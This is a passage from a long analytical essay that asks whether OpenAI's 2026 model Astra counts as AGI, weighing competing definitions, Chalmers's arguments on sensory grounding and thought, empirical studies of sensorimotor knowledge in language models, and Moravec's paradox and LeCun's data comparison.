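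His company had a large financial stake in the answer. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that Huang's post promised another 400,000 of its chips. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns. Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to discount his authority, and he gave readers no argument to judge instead.

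### Which achievements were Astra's

The AGI Society comparison is careful not to credit every AI achievement of autumn 2026 to whichever model is in the news. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra produced that proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis was made with Anthropic's Claude.

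Astra's own mathematical results were more modest, though still new. According to OpenAI's launch page, it helped show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the 240 that the mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently reached. It also improved a term, unchanged for more than eighty years, in a result about unusually large gaps between primes.

A definition of AGI applies to one system at a time, unless the speaker means the whole industry, as Drexler did. No single system has both Claude's proof and Astra's office skills, so the two can't be counted together when judging whether a system is AGI.

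The scores in the AGI Society comparison match OpenAI's launch page, but several need a qualification:

- The 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, gives partial credit for unfinished tasks and covers only tasks that work without internet access.
- Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, is below the 65.0% that OpenAI lists for Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model.
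- With the adapter, Astra beat the human baseline for moves on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3. The baseline is the median for people who finished each level, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, so it leaves out everyone who failed and is harder to beat than a true average.
- For Turing's imitation game, the comparison relies on "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from Astra's predecessors.
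- It links Brockman's remark that "we're there" to the Stratechery interview. The published transcript doesn't contain that line, which comes from the press briefing.

OpenAI's figures also show Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 65.7 and Astra 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. If broad test results made Astra AGI, Fable 5.1 had at least as good a claim, but neither Brockman nor Huang called it AGI.

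### The verdicts

Two of the critics who replied in September proposed their own standards. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It called Astra meaningful progress but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

Gary Marcus objected within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports. Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet, in which success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus estimated that Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

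The table applies these standards and some older ones to Astra as it stood in September 2026. "Not tested" means nobody seems to have published a result that would settle the question.

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Writes software, operates programs, answers questions in most fields | Met |
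| Turing's imitation game | Conversation that a judge can't tell from a person's | Results from earlier GPT models only | Not tested |
| Fridman's question to Huang | Starting a business and growing it to $1 billion | None offered | Not tested |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | 59.3% on one set of office tasks; no comparison with workers across the economy | Not tested |
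| Brockman, earlier in 2026 | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0; 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows | Not met |
| DeepMind's "competent" level | At least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | No agreed list of tasks | Not tested |
| Ten-ability score | 100 points out of 100 | Published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Not tested |
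| ARC Prize | Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as people do | 62.7% with the standard harness, 99.9% with the adapter | Not met |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten difficult tasks | Marcus's own estimate of one or two | Not met |
| Nilsson's employment test | Every job that people do for pay | Works only through a computer | Not met |
| Coffee test | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen | No reported attempt | Not tested |

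Several of these verdicts are open to challenge, including the only "met", which depends on an argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas. He told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language". Language models train on a single task, predicting the next word, but doing that well requires a lot of knowledge about the world. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. Musser objects that language is a separate faculty in people, since some patients with brain damage lose their words but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that models have no such clean separation. He seems right about how widely the models can be used, but his definition sets no minimum standard of performance, so a system could meet it while doing everything badly.

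Joscha Bach expects more of the "G" in AGI. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from much less reading, without needing to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark. Both objections concern how good the system is or how it learned, which Agüera y Arcas deliberately leaves out of his definition.

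The ARC Prize row is the closest call. With the adapter, Astra solved nearly all the games in fewer moves than people. Before the benchmark came out, ARC Prize expected that people would still need fewer moves than AI. It now says that people still have this advantage over brute-force approaches, but that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's mechanics. The verdict is still "not met" because of the harness.

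ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard setup. Someone could fairly object that the human players kept their memories between moves, and the adapter gave Astra something similar.

"As efficiently" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to moves or money. Astra is more efficient than people in moves but far less efficient in money. Its best standard run cost about $26,000. Even if that run had covered all 135 games in the benchmark, it would have cost about $193 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Neither measure covers "any skill", which a set of closed games with fixed rules can't test.

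Astra doesn't seem to meet Brockman's earlier standard. OpenAI reports that it completes 41.4% of office workflows, and a system that can do almost any computer task should complete more. However, benchmark designers pick tasks that are hard for current models, so Astra's success rate on an ordinary day's work could be much higher, but nobody has measured it.

Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but such failures would disqualify Astra only under definitions of general AI that require every human ability. A system can do worse than a child at a few tasks and still outperform the median adult at most others.

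### Whether AGI can be both undefined and distant

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she also doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, but for a different reason. She thinks no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's and Huang's confidence, but it is an equally good reason not to say that Astra has fallen short.

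The forecast that AGI is "undefined and distant" has the same problem, and it can survive only as the claim that AGI is distant on every reasonable definition. Let $D$ be the set of reasonable definitions, and let $t(d)$ be the number of years until some machine satisfies definition $d$, counted as zero if one already does. AGI is then at least $T$ years away, whatever the speaker means by it, only if

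$$\min_{d \in D} t(d) \ge T$$

The opposite claim, that AGI is here whatever the speaker means by it, is true only if

$$\max_{d \in D} t(d) = 0$$

The minimum is zero if Astra meets at least one definition, and the maximum is greater than zero if there is at least one that no machine meets. The table contains both kinds of definition, so both claims need qualification. Aguilera Briones likewise explains that because people define AGI differently, they can use much the same evidence to argue either that it has arrived or that it is decades away.

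A forecaster could defend removing Agüera y Arcas's row on the grounds that his definition is too easy to satisfy, but that still wouldn't support the forecast. Six of the remaining ten definitions are untested, and the lack of a result doesn't show that a goal is far away. For example, we don't know whether Astra already matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

The four "not met" verdicts don't show that AGI is far off either. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose so quickly in 2026 that falling short on that benchmark is little evidence of a long wait. Nilsson's test is more likely to be a distant goal, because it includes every manual job. But a forecaster who relies on it has chosen a definition of AGI, and should no longer call AGI undefined.

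A more charitable reading of "undefined" is that nobody understands general intelligence well enough to specify it, and that engineers can't build what they can't specify. This would make the two halves of the forecast consistent, but engineers often build things before they understand them. Evolution produced human intelligence without a specification, and developers trained language models to predict words before anyone could explain most of what the models turned out to be able to do. Lack of understanding makes the date harder to predict, which is a reason for a wider range of dates, including early ones.

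### Whether disagreement is a sign of closeness

People argue about whether AGI exists far more than they did twenty years ago, which could mean either that the idea is incoherent or that AGI is near. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared approaching AGI to driving towards a region with only loose boundaries.

Suppose a family drives from Paris to the Alps. At Dijon, nobody in the car thinks they have reached the Alps. Near Chambéry, with mountains on several sides, one passenger says they are in the Alps and another says these are only the foothills. Their argument started because they were getting close, and it doesn't show that the idea of the Alps is confused.

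In 2007 nobody seriously proposed an existing program as AGI. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig did, and by 2026 the heads of large companies were doing so. This looks like the family's drive to the Alps, where disagreement about whether they have arrived grows as they get closer. If the target were incoherent, such as the most beautiful village in France, they could disagree just as much an hour from Paris as at the end of the trip.

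Growing disagreement over whether a model counts as general AI is still weak evidence that general AI is near. Far more money now depends on the label, and that alone would produce more announcements and more rebuttals. A model that keeps improving at computer work could also meet more and more of the cognitive definitions without getting any closer to the physical ones. Machines could meet the last definition decades after the first.

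### Who moved the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard after seeing the result. Musser writes that researchers used to redraw the line between people and machines whenever a program crossed it, as they did after chess, Go and the first chatbots, and that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it.

Forrester, a consultancy, makes the charge against Marcus. He helped develop the ten-ability definition, but when Huang made his claim, he turned to the ten tasks from the bet, several of which Forrester thinks are closer to superintelligence. According to a comment by Marcus quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion, he and Brundage agreed on their tasks at the end of 2024, before the ten-ability definition came out and well before Astra. So he didn't invent a harder standard in response, but he did choose the harder of two standards he had supported.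 The easier one couldn't have settled the argument, because nobody had published a score for Astra on it.

ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice as models improved, which looks suspicious from the outside. It argues that a test only samples what a definition covers, so the test can change while the definition stays the same. It also urged caution about perfect scores when it launched ARC-AGI-3, months before Astra's release. Its plans for the next tests are harder to defend. It is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself repeatedly. Most people have never done anything like either, so a system could fail those tests and still match a typical person.

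The people announcing AGI have been less consistent. Huang used a billion-dollar company as his standard in March but gave none in September. Brockman went from "70 to 80% there" to "there" within months, and dropped the description of computer tasks that would have let others check his claim. Sam Altman dismissed AGI as a marketing term but suggested in the same podcast that it was "sort of" here, Information Age reported. Walsh agreed that it is a marketing term, but said it matters to a company that has to keep raising money.

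A standard is fair to both sides if people write it down before the result and don't change it afterwards. One of the oldest candidates dates from 1970, when the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Today's models can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but greasing a car still requires a body.

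## Whether meaning and thought require senses

A machine that can't grease a car might still be able to think about cars. Many definitions of AGI count only mental work, and under those definitions a machine needs senses only if thinking depends on them. Some researchers argue that it does, because a language model trained on text has never seen or touched anything, so its words mean nothing to it and it doesn't really think.

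The philosopher David Chalmers examined this argument in an address to the American Philosophical Association in January 2023. The published version, by Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding*, puts it roughly like this:

1. Language models have no senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses.
3. Therefore language models don't genuinely think.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Chalmers states the second premise more exactly as the claim that, necessarily, anything that thinks at a given time was able to sense at that time or earlier. This allows someone who loses all sensation in an accident to go on thinking. The premise has to hold for every possible thinker, because a rule about humans alone wouldn't apply to machines. Aquinas, whom supporters often quote, held that everything in the human intellect comes through the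 senses, but he also believed that angels think without senses.

### The dictionary and the octopus

The best-known reason for the second premise is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find each string of unfamiliar shapes explained with more unfamiliar shapes. Looking those up would lead only to more shapes, never to an actual horse or river. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, compare this to a merry-go-round with no way off.

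Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He thought the problem could be solved, but some of the symbols had to be tied to sensory images and to the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. A system that could recognise horses and stripes could then learn "zebra" from a definition. Harnad expected neural networks to supply the sensory part, so he never claimed that machines couldn't mean anything. In *Language writ large*, he describes today's language models as completely lacking sensorimotor grounding, and suggests that constraints built into language at a large scale may explain some of their coherence.

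In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised the same worry about language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers both people. Its replies may look sensible, but Bender and Koller say the octopus doesn't mean anything by words such as "coconut".

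They also predicted that the octopus would be caught when asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never encountered the objects involved and couldn't give a useful answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they retell the story with an octopus that the islanders might never detect. This preserves the intuition about meaning but has a serious drawback. It drops the original prediction of a failure that anyone could check, and is compatible with an octopus that can say anything a person can say.

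### Whether language models lack senses

Chalmers identifies three features in the ordinary idea of a sense. A sense brings in information from outside, involves a certain kind of experience, and represents things in an analogue way, as a picture does. To be fair to his opponents, he counts anything with at least one of these features as a sense. Text input then qualifies as a thin sort of sense, because it comes from outside the model.

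The premise is also out of date for most leading models, which take in images and often sound. But Chalmers doubts that this matters as much as it seems to. An image file reaches the model as a string of numbers, just as text does, and nobody knows whether either produces any experience.

The octopus also shows why having senses isn't enough. A real octopus sees fish, tastes the water and feels the cable under its arms, but it has no link between the signal for "coconut" and actual coconuts. A defender of grounding should therefore ask whether a system's senses are connected to its words, not just whether it has any.

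Models trained on captioned pictures pass part of this test. In one common method, the model converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called vectors, and learns to predict which caption belongs with which picture. Training moves the vectors for a photograph of a coconut and its caption closer together. This method links words to what photographs show, but the model learns about a coconut's weight, its smell and the effort of cracking it open mostly from words.

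### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers mainly attacks the second premise. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses, including a sense of its own body, or any mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, in which a man is created fully grown and floats in empty space with his sight covered and his limbs apart, so that he perceives nothing. Avicenna was sure that this man would still know that he existed. But the man has senses that he isn't using, so he isn't quite a pure thinker. Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author, wasn't one either, since she had touch, taste and smell. Chalmers knows of no human case and thinks that a baby born with no working senses would very probably never learn to think.

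Chalmers argues that we can imagine, without any obvious contradiction, an AI system with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless something defeats the inference. He considers several objections that might defeat it, and they all fail in a similar way. For example, some psychologists argue that concepts are made partly of sensory experience. That is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and the objection requires it to be true of every concept. Theories that tie thought to the body, to action or to the environment likewise have good support as accounts of some thoughts, but little as accounts of all thought.

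Being able to imagine something doesn't reliably show that it is possible. People who knew no chemistry could easily imagine water without hydrogen, which cannot exist. Thinking might likewise have a hidden ingredient that depends on the senses. Chalmers replies that a machine lacking only this ingredient would be doing something we could call "schminking", which would be as good as thinking in many ways. A metaphysician may find this reply evasive, but it is strong for a forecast about what machines will do, because a schminker that could prove theorems and draft contracts would compete for the same jobs as a thinker.

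The baby born without senses is a more serious problem because it suggests that senses might be necessary for learning to think, even if someone who had already learned could think without them. Language models avoid this obstacle by learning from an enormous amount of text written by people who had senses. They are not pure thinkers by Chalmers's strict definition, and he doesn't claim that they think, only that their lack of senses doesn't prove that they don't.

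### The limits Chalmers concedes

A pure thinker could have concepts of itself, logic, mathematics, cause and truth. It could also form abstract hypotheses about the outside world, such as that something other than itself causes its thoughts, or that three unknown quantities obey a certain law. It could not fully grasp the concepts "red", "painful", "loud", "walking" or "dancing", and it could not point to an object in front of it and think "that". Chalmers suspects it would also lack part of the ordinary idea of space, though it could do geometry as mathematics.

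A being without senses that had no connection to water or to Barack Obama couldn't think about either in the normal way. Language removes much of this restriction. Most people who think about Obama have never met him, and the being would be in the same position if it could read. Its grasp of colour would still resemble that of Mary, a character in a thought experiment who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" correctly and answer questions about it, but she doesn't know what red looks like.

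Text can also reveal much about how things are arranged. In *Can Large Language Models Think*, Chalmers (2023) gives the example of a large collection of questions and answers about the New York subway, where one answer might say that City Hall is three stops downtown from 8th Street. Enough such answers fix the order of the stations and where the lines cross. A network of 400 stations allows 159,600 different journeys, counting each direction separately, so a system that works out the map can predict answers while storing far less than one that memorises every route. Training a model to predict text could therefore lead it to build a map without being shown one.

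The Riemann proof is good evidence that a machine can do number theory without a body. But on this account, number theory belongs to the area where senses matter least, so the proof provides almost no evidence about whether a machine understands what it is like to climb a hill.

### What a word needs in order to refer

A subway map built from text might have every station in the right place and still not be about trains. The same diagram could describe water pipes. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore ask what connects a model's internal states to particular things in the world. They find five meanings of "grounding" in the research literature:

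- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it stands for, such as "dog" to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to stored sights, sounds or movements.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of facts.

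They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. Tying the word "dog" to a mental picture of a dog connects two things inside the same head, but it doesn't explain what makes the picture a picture of dogs. They imagine a recorder that captures everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have ample sensorimotor grounding. But it would learn from recordings that other beings had made, much as a language model learns from their writing.

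On their account, an internal state refers to something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and training or evolution selected it for carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it wasn't selected to do so, so it can't misrepresent it. Cells in the visual part of the brain evolved to respond to edges, so it is an error when one fires and there is no edge.

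Language models can meet the first requirement indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because their words trace back, through teachers and books, to people who have. A model's words trace back to those people in the same way. For the second requirement, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to training after pre-training, when human raters reward truthful answers. This selects for internal states that help the model get facts right. In a blog post about their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, written after its final publication, they add that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces. They also repeat the paper's conclusion that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

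Human raters reward what they believe, which weakens the argument that their feedback connects a model to the world. Where raters share a mistake, training reinforces it. Training on computer code is a better example, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But those tests connect the model to facts about computers, not to facts about other things, such as dogs.

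Other critics doubt that reference is worth much even if models have it. A commenter under the post objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding more causes and effects changes nothing in principle. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what a model gains from reference if reference isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière had already said they weren't claiming that the models understand, so these objections don't refute their conclusion but do make it less important. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that reference is the kind of grounding that matters, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

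### What models recover from text

Experiments can test the narrower question of how closely a model's knowledge of sensory things resembles a person's. Xu, Peng and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). They used about 4,442 English words that people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measured general qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. Six measured how much people experience it through each of six senses, including feelings inside the body. Five measured how much they act on it with each of five parts of the body. "Flower", for example, had a score for smell and another for the torso.

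Xu and colleagues gave four models nearly the same instructions, four times each. They then compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | Trained on | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
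|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models did best on the general scales and worst on movement. This pattern hardly changed when Xu and colleagues adjusted for how concrete each word was, so difficulty with concrete words doesn't fully explain it. They suggest that the models did poorly on movement because writers seldom describe it in detail. Someone who writes "she picked up the cup" leaves out the grip and the turn of the wrist because readers already know them.

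The effect of the pictures is harder to determine. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each scale was related to vision in people's ratings, then checked whether the models with visual training had improved most on the visual scales. The link to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across scales between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 26% between PaLM and Gemini. But GPT-4 was also more capable than GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published enough about its training to separate these causes.

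The taste results suggest that pictures weren't the only reason GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's agreement with people about taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another. For GPT-4 the gap was 0.05. GPT-4 can't have learned what things taste like from photographs, and people's taste ratings had almost no correlation with their visual ones. More text, or better use of the same text, is a more likely explanation.

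Further training on text can also narrow the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work by Wu and colleagues in which models gave much better sensory ratings after training on a sample of human ratings. The models improved without acquiring a new sense, either because they already had some of the knowledge and needed to learn how people use the scale, or because the human ratings supplied what was missing.

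A large model may have been trained on the published ratings, which would make its knowledge look better than it is. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) guards against this by using simple word vectors, which record only how words occur together in text. It fits a formula that predicts people's ratings from the vectors, then tests the formula on words not used to fit it. The result is a lower limit on the sensory information in language, since a more powerful model might extract more from the same text.

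Recent work on abstract concepts doesn't fit a simple division in which text is enough for abstract ideas and senses are needed for concrete ones. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) argues that language models anchor the meaning of abstract concepts differently from people. A lack of senses doesn't obviously explain the difference, since people can't see or touch justice either. But Qiu (2025) reports that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone, and that they match both people's judgements and patterns of brain activity. These findings may be compatible, because a model can arrange concepts much as people do on one measure and differ sharply on another. A claim that a model is "human-like" therefore needs to specify the measure, as does a claim that it is "human-level".

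### What people born blind know about colour

Studying people born blind can show how much someone can learn about a sense without having it. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes studies since the 1980s in which blind people judged which colours are most alike. Their answers varied more than those of sighted people but often correlated well with them. This suggests that the philosopher John Locke was wrong to think that people born blind couldn't understand colour at all.

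In 2021, Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people about the colours of familiar objects. Sighted people agreed with one another more than blind people did about what colour a thing commonly is. But the groups did equally well at judging how likely two things of the same kind, picked at random, are to share a colour. Both knew that two strawberries or two fire engines will probably match and that two pairs of trousers may not. They gave similar reasons, explaining that fruit has its colour by nature while people choose the colour of their clothes.

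Some blind participants said that polar bears are black, to absorb heat in the cold, while sighted participants said they are white, for camouflage in the snow. A polar bear's skin is black under its fur. The blind participants were mistaken about the fur because they lacked one visual fact, but they had reasoned sensibly from what they knew about animals and climate.

The comparison with language models is limited because people born blind have every other sense and a lifetime of moving among objects. Kim and colleagues also argue that people fit what they hear into theories about causes, whereas the text-analysis programs of the time learned only which words go together. Their study is evidence against the claim that each concept needs its own sense, but it can't show that someone could have concepts with no senses at all.

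Abstract words in ordinary conversation pose the same problem for strict theories of grounding. Trott cites an estimate by Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter that any five words of speech have a 73% chance of including one at least as abstract as "idea". Some theorists answer that people understand abstract words through physical metaphors, such as saying that Christmas is approaching. This explanation works well for words about time, but nobody has a convincing metaphor for "maybe".

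### Whether text and pictures lead to the same place

If text carries much of the structure of the visible world, a model trained on text and a model trained on pictures should organise things similarly. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe several studies from 2021 to 2023 that found this. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images. They could convert one type of model's vectors into the other's with a fairly simple mapping, and the fit was better for larger models. Merullo and colleagues fed a vision model's output into a language model through a similar mapping and often got accurate captions.

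Colour gives a smaller and clearer example. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3, which had no visual training, a few colour names with the codes that screens use, such as red with 255, 0, 0. GPT-3 was then good at producing suitable codes for new names. Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour words inside language models resembles a colour space designed to reflect how people perceive differences between colours.

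Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that having a similar structure to something isn't enough to refer to it. A ring of twelve points, each with two neighbours, fits the months of the year and the hours on a clock equally well, so something else has to determine which it represents. In Patel and Pavlick's experiment, a few examples did this for colour words, and the relations the model had already learned between those words then supplied most of the remaining links to colours.

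The forecast that AGI is distant assumes that sensory grounding will take a long time to supply. For vision, these experiments suggest that a text model has already learned much of what it needs, and that connecting it to pictures takes only a modest amount of further training. Touch and movement may be harder, because the internet holds billions of captioned photographs but very few recordings of what a hand feels.

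The studies used models that are small and old by 2026 standards, and they focused on things people often write about. Newer systems may also differ from people in ways such comparisons miss. Coelho Mollo and Millière now take seriously the possibility that a model's internal states represent features of the world for which people have no concept.

### Whether senses improve reasoning

Even if thought is possible without senses, senses might make it better. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) proposes comparing text-only models with grounded ones. If their representations don't measurably differ, there is little reason to say that grounding matters. If they do, data from people should eventually show which is closer to the human mind.

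In an early comparison, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without vision on standardised exams, including those for law school, and Chalmers reports that the scores were usually equal or very close. He expects similar results from any sufficiently powerful models that have the same information, because a picture can be turned into a written description and back. But the exams favour text because they use questions that can be expressed in words, so the comparison leaves out problems that people solve by looking, such as whether a sofa will fit round the bend in a staircase.

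Even on visual puzzles, today's models may reason better in words. Khoja and Hiscott found that the best models of 2025 did better on Raven's pattern puzzles with a written description than with the picture. A person would normally find the picture easier. In this case, vision did not give the models a better way to think than language did.

### Understanding and ability

On 24 March 2023, New York University held a public debate titled *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* Yann LeCun, the psychologist Brenden Lake and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that they do, against Chalmers, Lupyan and the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick.

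In his debate slides, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding* (2023), Chalmers answered that models don't need senses for thinking and understanding in general, but arguably do for some kinds. He also said they don't need senses to perform well enough on cognitive tasks. He rejected the question of whether current models understand, answering with the Zen reply "mu". He thought language models might behave as if they understand without having the experience of understanding, and that any dispute beyond that distinction was about words.

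Because meaning and ability are distinct, philosophers can argue about meaning for years without helping anyone forecast what AI will be able to do. On Bender and Koller's view, an octopus that imitated the islanders' messages without ever being detected would still mean nothing by them, but it could do work that relies on messages, such as running a mail-order business. Meaning can also be present without ability. A woman paralysed from birth can talk about bicycles, understand how steering works and direct a repair, but she can't ride one.

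The ratings collected by Xu and colleagues have the same limitation. If a model matches people's ratings of how strongly they associate "swing" with their arms, that doesn't show it could use a hammer, and a model that gets the rating wrong might still give good advice on choosing one. Chalmers's prediction about cognitive tasks has held up well in mathematics and programming, but the evidence for physical tasks has to come from machines that act. LeCun's case for senses depends more on how quickly a small child learns from what it sees than on what words mean, and engineers can test that claim about learning.

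## Whether human-level ability requires a body and physical experience

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to computers. Programs of the time could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as a first-year university student, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) remembers this as a shock.

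In a 1988 book, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. People now call this Moravec's paradox. If it holds, machines could do most office work and still be unable to do simple physical tasks such as clearing a table.

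### Why the easy things might be hard

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain evolved to do both very well. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly. They don't notice how badly because, until recently, they had nothing to compare themselves with.

He expected faster computers to close much of the gap, and estimated that imitating a whole brain would take ten trillion operations a second. A modern data-centre chip performs roughly a hundred times as many. Robots still can't run a household, so computing power can't have been the only thing missing.

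Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill's age doesn't fully explain how hard it is for computers. Basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do. He therefore adds a second condition, that the skill must have mattered enough to survival and reproduction for evolution to keep improving it. He also points out that the human genome is far too small to store settings for the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution therefore can't have passed down detailed knowledge of the world directly, though it could have passed down a good design for learning.

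Erdil proposes a practical way to predict which tasks machines will take over first, based on how much people differ at them. People differ little at skills that evolution has strongly optimized, such as walking across a room, while the best mathematicians produce far more than typical ones. Tasks with large gaps between people should be automated first. In December 2024 he expected mathematics, research and software to be automated before car repair, plumbing and surgery, and the mathematical results of 2026 fit that order.

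Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find these tasks uninteresting and mostly discuss the ones on which people and machines differ, so the pattern they see comes from leaving the other tasks out. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning made it easy around 2012.

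His criticism is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law. A simpler account explains much of the same evidence: machines do well where they have plenty of examples or a quick way to check answers. The internet is full of text but has almost no recordings of muscle commands. If the problem is a lack of data, companies can pay people to record more, but if evolution found a much better way to learn, more recordings may not be enough.

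### A four-year-old's data

LeCun's best-known argument for physical experience compares the data that reach a child with the data in a model's training text. In the version that ITHome reported on 30 November 2026, a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. In terabytes (TB), each a million megabytes, that gives

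$$\text{text: } (20\text{ to }30)\times 10^{12} \times 3 \text{ bytes} = 60\text{ to }90 \text{ TB}$$

$$\text{child: } 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ TB}$$

LeCun estimates that a small child has already taken in about 100 TB of data through the eyes, roughly as much as the largest models get from nearly everything people have written. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

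LeCun's estimate of the child's lead over the models in data received has shrunk from fiftyfold to less than twofold, but his conclusion has stayed the same. In March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he put the optic nerves at 20 megabytes a second and the models' training data at ten trillion tokens of two bytes each, which gave the fiftyfold lead. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), a data scientist's notes, derives the 20 megabytes from two eyes, a million nerve fibres in each, and ten bytes per fibre per second. Allowing one byte per fibre gives the later figure of 2 megabytes a second.

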